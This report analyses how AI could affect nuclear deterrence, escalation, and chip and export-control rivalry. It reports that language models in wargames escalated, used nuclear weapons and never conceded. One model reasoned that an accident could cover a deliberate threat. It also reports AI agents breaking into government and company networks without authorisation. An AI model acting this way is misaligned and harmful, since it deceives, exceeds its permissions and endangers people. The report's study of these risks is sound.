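Govind Pimpale, a researcher at an American think tank, makes the fullest recent case that AI could make deterrence fail. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million. The other side can then always afford to build more missiles than the defender can stop. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender could afford more than enough interceptors.

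Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford several huge projects at once:

- Radar satellites would look for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface, and laser satellites would search the top 200 metres of the sea in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow any submarine they found.
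- The same radar satellites would track missile trucks.
- Very accurate missiles would destroy silos with small warheads. Pimpale estimates that such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders less reluctant to order it.
- Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would stop the missiles that survived.

The victim might be unable to adapt in time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI revealed a flaw in the design, replacing the fleet would take decades.

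Pimpale's estimate of the savings looks optimistic. He draws on the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up 50% to 70% of spending. Even if AI made both free, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of today's level. To cut total costs to a tenth, the companies would also have to cut at least two-thirds of what they spend on production, including materials and welding. Some of this may be possible. For example, a star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand.

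### Finding submarines and trucks

Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, say that new technologies could either expose mobile weapons or help hide them. The evidence so far suggests that submarines are easier to hide than to find. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that some have collided underwater.

In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar (listening for a submarine's own noise) would improve detection. He called the gains "evolutionary rather than revolutionary", and thought it highly unlikely that missile submarines would become vulnerable in the coming decades. His findings contradict Pimpale's hopes for satellites.

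Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because new sensors are easier to use near home than in distant waters. Chinese and Russian missile submarines stay fairly close to their own coasts, where their navies can use sensors, mines and aircraft against American submarines that come looking for them. American missile submarines are so quiet, and have so much open ocean to hide in, that they need little protection. The forecast is less reassuring if AI can do 20 years of research in two, because better ways to find submarines could then arrive much sooner.

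AI has a better chance of finding missile trucks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that the United States probably already has more surveillance data than its analysts can examine. AI could search that data for trucks. Even if it only narrowed down where a truck might be, an attacker would need fewer warheads to bombard the area.

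The country that owns the trucks has cheap ways to respond, such as hanging nets over roads, driving faster or building fake trucks. Suppose it has 200 real launchers and 1,800 convincing fakes. An attacker with enough weapons to target 1,900 of the 2,000 trucks would miss ten real launchers on average.

Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) gives more general reasons to doubt that AI could find everything. Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), explains two of them. First, some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because the enemy has planted it, and more data of the same kind will not show which parts to ignore. Second, every new sensor adds information that a computer has to reconcile with the rest, and the computing power needed can grow faster than anyone can supply it, so the answer may come too late, after the truck has moved.

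Herbert Lin points out that the second argument holds only for the hardest cases. Real battlefields may be easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough. But the defender will try to make its own case as hard as possible. Geist expects AI to help it do so, with forged radio signals, doctored images and objects designed to fool image recognition. Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* reports that he calls these "fog-of-war machines". The defender can also test these tricks on its own forces, while the attacker has to guess what they are.

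### Cutting off the order to fire

An attacker might also try to block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command systems, and the hardest to assess. AI has quickly become better at cyberattacks, as AISI's tests on a simulated company network showed.

Nuclear command systems are much harder to disable than a company's network. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official interviewed with Winter-Levy, said the American one has more than 150 separate systems. Some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. Fearon proposes cutting the most important computers off from outside networks and protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. But isolation can fail, as it did when the Stuxnet worm reached computers that were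 not connected to the internet.

An intruder would probably need to stay inside the system for a long time, and a victim that discovered the intrusion might think a nuclear attack had begun. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union designed a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. But delaying the order to retaliate by even a few hours would give an attacker more time to hunt for the remaining weapons.

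### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defence is probably harder than a disarming strike. Most land-based missiles would travel between the United States and Russia or China in less than 30 minutes, and they can release decoys along with warheads. Winter-Levy said the United States was considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

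Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile soon after launch, before it released its decoys, but at any moment most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on an internet forum, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy a single North Korean missile. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost $160 million, compared with the $1 million that Pimpale estimates for the missile. The same interceptors could also protect against a missile launched later from somewhere else, but a rival could fire many at once from one area. Pimpale compares one interceptor with one missile and doesn't account for this.

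A country whose rival had a perfect missile shield could deliver its bombs in other ways. Russia, worried by American missile defences, has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances. Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs. This might preserve deterrence, but someone could find, steal or accidentally set off a bomb hidden in a city.

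### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

A disarming strike has to work against every weapon, so small chances of failure add up. Suppose a country has 200 launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
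|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

Even at 99.9%, the attacker faces nearly a one in five chance of nuclear retaliation.

Even imperfect missile defence could improve these odds. If each surviving launcher has one warhead and defences stop 90% of them, a strike that is 99% effective gives the attacker an 82% chance of escaping retaliation. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* therefore considers a combination of attack and defence more plausible than either alone. The combination works badly against submarines, which could each carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. If one fully loaded submarine survived, about 20 of its warheads would get through the same defences.

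The chances of destroying each launcher may not be independent. Suppose all 200 wait for orders from one command network, and the attacker has a 50% chance of disabling it for long enough to destroy them all. If the attacker fails to disable the network, it still has the 13% chance from before, so its overall chance of destroying every launcher is about 57%. A flaw in software that every launcher uses could have the same effect. In the extreme case, where the launchers either all survive or are all destroyed, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying any one launcher also has a 99% chance of destroying all 200.

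Finding a weakness that a rival's launchers share is therefore a more promising way to disarm it than hunting them one by one. A country can protect itself by using several kinds of weapon with different software and separate ways to receive orders. A shared weakness can also ruin an attack, because one unforeseen decoy might fool all the attacker's sensors at once.

An attacker would also have to know its odds of success. To be 95% sure that a method fails no more than once in 1,000 attempts, it would need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. A navy can practise following one submarine, but Fearon points out that nobody can rehearse a strike on a rival's whole arsenal. The attacker could simulate the strike millions of times, but any mistake about the rival's secret systems would be repeated in every run. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply believe an AI system's report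 of where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

The odds are much worse for a small nuclear state. If it had 20 launchers instead of 200, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each one would have an 82% chance of destroying them all. North Korea, Fearon's example of a weak state protected by nuclear weapons, is therefore among the states AGI would be most likely to expose to such an attack.

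*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mainly give countries more time. China could use that time well because it has its own AI industry. Russia has a huge arsenal but little advanced AI, so it might fall further behind every year. That may be too pessimistic, since camouflage netting and decoy trucks do not require advanced AI.

### Would these limits bind a superintelligence?

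Most of these arguments concern technology that people already understand. Rendall and colleagues suggest that speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them, since a gorilla would not have thought of a rifle.

Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If a country isolates its command network, someone can suppose that AGI will brainwash the people who run it. If the country plans to smuggle bombs past a missile shield, someone can suppose that AGI will detect all smuggling. Fearon argues that no policy could protect anyone against a machine with every power that physics allows, so the only rational response would be to destroy work on AGI everywhere. Racing to build such a machine would make little sense,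 because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

He thinks it is more useful to ask what AGI could not do. It could not travel faster than light, or predict a general's private coin toss to choose a line of attack. It also could not reliably forecast events that depend on countless details it cannot observe. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, by RAND researchers, similarly looks for limits in computing, information theory and the physical world that would bind even a superintelligence.

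Fearon gives a good reason not to base policy on the assumption that AGI will have unlimited powers, but he does not show that a disarming strike is impossible. Some of the limits he describes are also weak. For example, choosing a missile truck's next location by coin toss can stop an AGI from predicting where it will go, but doesn't hide where it is now.

The time it takes to build things may be a stronger limit. Even a superintelligence that designed a perfect sensor would need factories to make it and rockets to launch it, and a rival could see much of this. A cyberattack needs no new factories, so it might come without that warning. Lalwani accepts that very rapid progress in AI could change her conclusions.

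### What fear alone could do

Even a false belief that deterrence is failing could be dangerous. Fearon doubts that many leaders would plan a disarming strike in peacetime, since the possible gain would rarely justify the risk. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed its rival was about to neutralise its deterrent.

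Pimpale expects governments to react before anyone has finished the huge projects he describes. They might build more nuclear weapons, threaten each other's satellites, or adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress can also affect how much risk countries accept when they use AI in their nuclear forces.

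China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). This was possible because China needed only enough warheads to survive an attack to do terrible damage in return. If Chinese leaders believed that American AI could find nearly all of their weapons, they would consider 600 too few.

Building more launchers is slow and may not help much. Going from 200 to 400 would lower the chance of a successful disarming strike from 82% to 67%, if the attacker still had a 99.9% chance of destroying each one. A country that already has warning satellites and radars could adopt launch on warning much sooner, and an attacker would then have to expect many of the missiles to be launched before its own arrived. But a false alarm could start a nuclear war. The alarms of 1979 and 1983 ended harmlessly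 because officers questioned what their screens showed.

Quieter submarines, better decoys and separate command networks are safer remedies, because they make a disarming strike harder without giving leaders less time to think. A country that does not intend to strike first would even benefit if its rival adopted them, since a rival that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to fire early. But armed forces tend not to see a rival's improvements as a benefit. Stefanick quotes the head of US Pacific Command telling Congress in 2018 that an armed Chinese missile submarine would be a capability "that must be countered".

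## Could AI turn a crisis into a war faster than leaders can stop it?

Automated weapons and cyber defences could escalate a clash further than either government intended before leaders understood what was happening. This is called inadvertent escalation, where a conflict grows through error, speed or misreading. Accidents have rarely led to war, because leaders have usually had time to step back. AI is unlikely to replace leaders in deciding whether to fight, but it could leave them with less time and worse information.

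### From flash crash to flash war

The flash war takes its name from the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to a joint report by two American regulators, a large investment firm used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume and ignored the price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

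The programs had mostly done what their owners designed them to do. The crash came from the way they reacted to each other.

Something similar could happen between two navies near Taiwan if each had allowed its drones and cyber defences to respond to threats. Suppose one navy's drone aims its radar at an approaching drone from the other navy, which fires. The first navy's systems treat the shot as the start of an attack and jam the other fleet's communications. That fleet's systems treat the loss of communications as preparation for a larger strike and fire missiles. Ten minutes later, ships are burning and both presidents are learning of a battle their advisers cannot explain. Each president has to decide whether to stop shooting without knowing whether the other side will.

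Whether a fast exchange between AI systems escalates also depends on how strongly each one responds. If each system answers with 20% more force than it has just met, the tenth response is about six times as strong as the opening shot. With 20% less force each time, it is about a tenth as strong, and the clash dies out. Designers can check how their own systems respond, but AI Frontiers points out that rival military systems will probably meet for the first time in a real confrontation, because no government will reveal what its AI can do.

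CNAS (2021) reports that Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity" for the point at which combat moves too fast for humans to control, while some Americans call it "hyperwar". Nobody has the power to halt both sides in a battle the way a financial exchange can halt all its traders at once.

The American and Israeli war with Iran in 2026 suggests that fighting can speed up a great deal while political decisions stay slow. AI helped American forces strike more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. One military analysis, quoted by AI Frontiers, called the contest between Iranian launch crews and American drones a "90-second war" because each side had to find its target, fire and check the result so quickly. Yet the war lasted for months, and AI Frontiers found nothing to connect AI with the decision to start it.

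### Do wars start by accident?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey studied international wars since 1700 for *The Causes of War* (1973) and concluded that none was accidental. Governments often misjudge how long a war will last or who will win, but they choose to fight. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argued similarly in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that leaders who want to avoid a war can find ways to contain an accident during a crisis, while leaders who already want a war can use the accident as an excuse.

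Several military mistakes that did not lead to war support this view. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290. The ship had one of the most automated combat systems of its day, which correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was diving. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons.

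Restraint may be easier when a country loses a machine instead of a crew. In war games that Lin-Greenberg ran, players responded less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a strike on Iran and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion.

These cases are good evidence that a single accident seldom starts a war, but weaker evidence about the risk of a flash war, because each involved one mistake, after which the shooting stopped and leaders had hours or days to think.

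Leaders can also choose war because they are wrong about what has happened. On 4 August 1964 American sailors in the Gulf of Tonkin misread their sonar and radar and reported a North Vietnamese attack that never took place. President Johnson ordered air strikes within hours, and three days later Congress authorised him to use force in Vietnam. Johnson's government was already considering a larger war, which fits Lin-Greenberg's argument that leaders use incidents as excuses. But the false report made the decision easier, and AI could produce many more like it.

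### Language models as leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave when they play the leaders of countries in a crisis. In every game, eight copies of the same model each ran an imaginary country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from disarmament to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran ten games for each combination of model and scenario.

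All five models escalated early, sometimes very suddenly, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. Nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never ordered one, and nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in a scenario that began peacefully. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose them about 7% of the time, and once gave the reason, "We have it! Let's use it."

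Those models are now long out of date, and small changes could have made them more cautious. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful scenario with one small model. They added fewer than 50 words to its instructions, asking it to think about ways to de-escalate. Its average escalation score fell by 57%, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. This is encouraging for careful users, but a few badly chosen words might do as much harm.

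*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, from King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

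In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a severe nuclear option just short of all-out war, and the game then escalated it under a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally making a move more extreme than the player intended. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Nuclear moves led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time.

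A deadline could sharply change a model's behaviour. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly because it held back while they escalated. In the eight games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six. Anyone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it cautious, but real crises often come with ultimatums.

The rules of Payne's game probably exaggerate the danger. The side that took the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Nuclear fighting wore down each side's forces, but victory did not depend on how many of a side's people survived.

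A larger test in August 2026 produced much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini, to recommend single decisions instead of playing whole games. The researchers collected about 380,000 answers by varying the country and wording in 151 scenarios written by experts. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. The models recommended threatening nuclear use far more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

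These results conflict less than they seem to. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If every decision carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it at least once. The scoring, the deadlines and opponents that kept escalating may explain the rest of the gap.

The models' advice was also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues put the same crisis question to a model five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, some of its answers recommended a nuclear threat or attack and others did not. On average, the models recommended one in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. That difference may be reasonable, since the two countries have different strategies.

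A difference that depends on language is harder to defend. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues gave models the same history of nine rounds of rising tension and changed only the language. They report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

None of these experiments can predict what a real government would do. The models had no cities to lose, did not have to argue with generals, allies or voters, and had to choose from fixed lists of options. In a small check, Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options. In arms control scenarios, 14 answers did so, and all of them proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the list had not allowed. Jensen and colleagues also did not collect human answers for comparison. Payne cites an earlier experiment that compared models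 with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of those tested and might behave differently. But a model whose recommendation can change with the deadline, the language or a second try is a poor guide in a nuclear crisis.

### Who decides to launch

Governments have found it fairly easy to promise that people will stay in charge of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France did so in 2022. China hesitated, and The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) suggests that it did not want to look as though Washington had talked it into the promise. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) reports that Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the principle in Lima on 16 November 2024. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven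 of the nine nuclear states have made a statement of this kind, all except Israel and North Korea.

RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries remain free to use AI in the rest of the command system, for example to detect missiles or sort intelligence.

President Trump and Xi appear to have reached a broader agreement in Shenzhen in November 2026. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. This would cover drones and cyberattacks as well as nuclear weapons. However, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it will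 work. The details matter because an officer could be involved but have little control, for example by approving a list of targets in two seconds.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have still made no formal commitment to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. A treaty would have to define human control, which states understand very differently. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) suggests that, as a more practical step, nuclear states tell each other which features of AI systems they find destabilising.

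With its Dead Hand system, the Soviet Union came close to automating the decision to launch nuclear missiles. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how planners considered making the system fully automatic, but leaders settled on a partly automatic version called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets. These would fly over the country and transmit the launch order to the remaining missiles.

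Perimeter could have made a crisis safer by letting leaders who feared a surprise attack wait instead of launching at the first alarm. They could switch it on, confident that retaliation would follow even if they died. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not discourage an enemy from trying to kill the leadership. A government that feared an AI-assisted attack on its command network might build something similar, and might automate more of it.

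AI Frontiers argues that no government will let AI decide on a nuclear launch, because political leaders would never give up the most important decision of their lives. In China, only Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 published Chinese military requests for AI projects found none about nuclear decisions, though the most secret projects would not be published. The Soviet Perimeter system also supports the argument, because even leaders who feared a surprise attack kept officers in charge of the last step.

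### Misleading and rushing leaders

Even a president with sole authority to order a launch depends on other people, and increasingly on software, to know what is happening. An AI system might misidentify a missile or leave a crucial doubt out of a summary. Enemies could also feed it false data or spread forged videos. AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and shared them.

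AI can also leave leaders less time. Missile warning systems have traditionally given them about 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an attack and choose a response. AI Frontiers argues that hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI to steer around defences, could cut this to under ten minutes. That may be too pessimistic for countries with warning satellites, which can still detect the weapon's launch rocket, though perhaps not where the weapon is going. People who have to decide quickly tend to seize on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them.

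A crisis also makes a false alarm more believable. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, an alarm is only about 1% likely to be real, and officers are right to doubt it. If leaders think a crisis has raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 100, they should conclude that the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real. Forged videos or a mistaken AI report could raise leaders' estimate of the chance of an attack even if the real danger hasn't changed.

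*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) argues that AI could instead reduce the risk of nuclear war if governments use it well, partly by making early warning more reliable. In the example, cutting false alarms to one day in 10,000 would remove nine out of ten chances for a mistake. But an alarm during the crisis would then seem about 99% certain to be real, so an officer would be less likely to question a false one.

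### When an AI breaks into another state's network

AI agents could also cause a crisis without anyone ordering an attack. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) reports that news of an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government website broke in September, during Xi's state visit to Washington. The article describes the intrusion as the first incident to raise the prospect of AI committing hostile acts without a political decision. Australia is an American ally, so it had little reason to suspect the US government of being behind the intrusion.

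China would have reason to suspect the US government if an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese military network during a dispute over Taiwan. Investigators in Beijing would trace the agent to a company that also works for the Pentagon. They could not easily tell whether it was collecting information or preparing sabotage, because both require gaining access and avoiding discovery. The US government would explain that the agent had acted on its own, but governments often deny their cyberattacks. If China retaliated or put its forces on alert, American officials might see that as the first hostile move.

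Leaders could also mistake a deliberate attack for an accident. A government could order an attack and blame it on a runaway AI agent, and every real accident would make that excuse more believable. In Payne's games, only the side that caused an accidental escalation knew it was an accident, and 86% of the games included at least one. One model's reasoning included the idea that its accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

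### What hotlines and incident notices could do

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. In 2013 the United States and Russia added a direct line for serious cyber incidents. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes proposals for a hotline between the United States and China for incidents involving autonomous AI. Under these proposals, the two countries would also put nuclear systems off limits and require people to control any cyberattack with serious consequences.

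A notice would be more convincing if the other side could check it. The sender could say which systems the agent had entered and which addresses it was using, then announce when it would shut the agent down. If the intrusion stopped on schedule, this would show that the sender could control the agent and was willing to give up whatever access the agent had gained, but it would not prove that the intrusion had been an accident.

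A government cannot report an incident that it does not know about. OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and slow to tell Australia about the other intrusion. For a hotline to work, countries would need to require companies to monitor their agents closely and report any intrusion into foreign systems within hours. Companies might resist, because a quick report could expose them to lawsuits before they knew the facts.

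A call also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. An explanation may also come too late. India took two days to admit that it had fired the missile into Pakistan, so Pakistan had to decide how to respond without an explanation.

Hotlines are therefore most useful for intrusions that unfold over days. They could do little about a ten-minute clash between drones unless both sides had already limited what their weapons could do without permission.

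## Could the contest over chips and data centres lead to war?

The contest over chips is unlikely to start a war between the United States and China by itself. But it makes the two countries more hostile to each other, and American chip controls leave China with less to lose if a war stopped chip production in Taiwan. Data centres have also become targets in wars fought for other reasons, as when Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in 2026.

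### From lithography to electricity

AI chips depend on companies in several countries. Manufacturers print the circuits of the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine costs around $200 million and contains American and German parts. The American parts give the US government a say in who can buy the machines, and ASML has never delivered one to China.

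TSMC in Taiwan makes chips that other companies design, and it had about 70% of this business in 2025, according to the research firm TrendForce. Taiwan makes close to 90% of the most advanced chips. Nvidia designs the chips in most AI data centres. Google and Amazon design some of their own, but they also rely on TSMC, so buying from Nvidia's competitors does little to reduce dependence on Taiwan. AI chips also need very fast memory, nearly all of which comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and an American one, Micron.

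China's strongest position is in rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use in powerful magnets and in chip-making equipment. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but the United States has most of the data centres. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters that Epoch could identify, and China about 15%.

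| Stage | Main suppliers | Approximate share | Who could cut off supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refining rare earths | China | Over 90% | China |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML | 100% | The Netherlands or the United States |
| Making the most advanced chips | Mainly TSMC | About 90% in Taiwan | Taiwan or the United States by law, China by force |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly 100% together | South Korea or the United States |
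| Designing AI chips | Nvidia | 80% to 90% | The United States |

A foreign government would have to attack a country's power supply or data centres to shut them down, because it could not do so by changing a trade rule.

### How export controls work

An export control makes companies get a government licence before they send certain goods abroad. American controls also cover many foreign goods made with American technology. TSMC uses American machines, for example, so it needs an American licence to make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese customer.

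The United States first imposed broad restrictions on sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. The rules covered chips that both calculated quickly and passed data to one another quickly. Nvidia responded by making a chip for China that calculated just as fast but had slower connections, and DeepSeek trained a leading model on about 2,000 of these chips. In October 2023 the United States restricted those chips too, so Nvidia designed the slower H20. The Netherlands and Japan also limited sales of chip-making machines, and in December 2024 the United States extended its restrictions to fast memory.

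*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts". In January 2025 President Biden's government issued a rule that would have required licences for chips worldwide and controlled some model weights. President Trump's government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and later let Nvidia sell previously blocked chips to China.

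Chinese companies have also found ways around the controls. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of about 140,000. Some companies bought chips through subsidiaries abroad, which the US government tried to stop with new guidance in 2026, according to The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?*.

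### The rule on rented chips

A Chinese company could also rent chips in a foreign data centre, which was usually legal. In 2009 the Commerce Department decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that American controls therefore did not stop data centres from serving customers in countries that could not buy the chips.

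A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. The Commerce Department's export control bureau said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies or to companies based in other countries under an American arms embargo.

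The threshold is low. Morrison Foerster puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, would reach it, according to Nvidia's published figures. That is less than 1% of the number of chips planned for each of the European Union's AI gigafactories.

Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the user is an American company. The same rule formally cancelled most of Biden's 2025 rule, including the controls on model weights.

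### China's controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and exports of agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Companies would need permission to export some designs for stacked AI chips.

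The proposal would still allow a great deal of trade. It does not cover foreigners who use Chinese models through websites and apps, or technology that companies have already made public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent the misuse of AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself. Such a control could make other countries safer too, but a government that wanted to keep its best models from rivals would have reason to give the same justification. In July, Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

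China can do more immediate harm with rare earths. It began requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025. That September, the United States extended its trade blacklists to companies at least half owned by firms already on them, as the Chinese trade scholar Cui sets out in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. Ten days later China announced much wider controls, which would have applied even to some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, as Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* explains. China also said it would decide case by case whether to allow exports for making advanced chips.

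Both countries paused their new measures after Trump and Xi met a few weeks later. China has extended its pause until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China has separately paused its limits on exporting other materials used in chips, such as gallium and germanium, to the United States. That pause ends on 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). The truce never included the April 2025 licences, which cover dysprosium and terbium, used in the magnets in electric cars and missiles.

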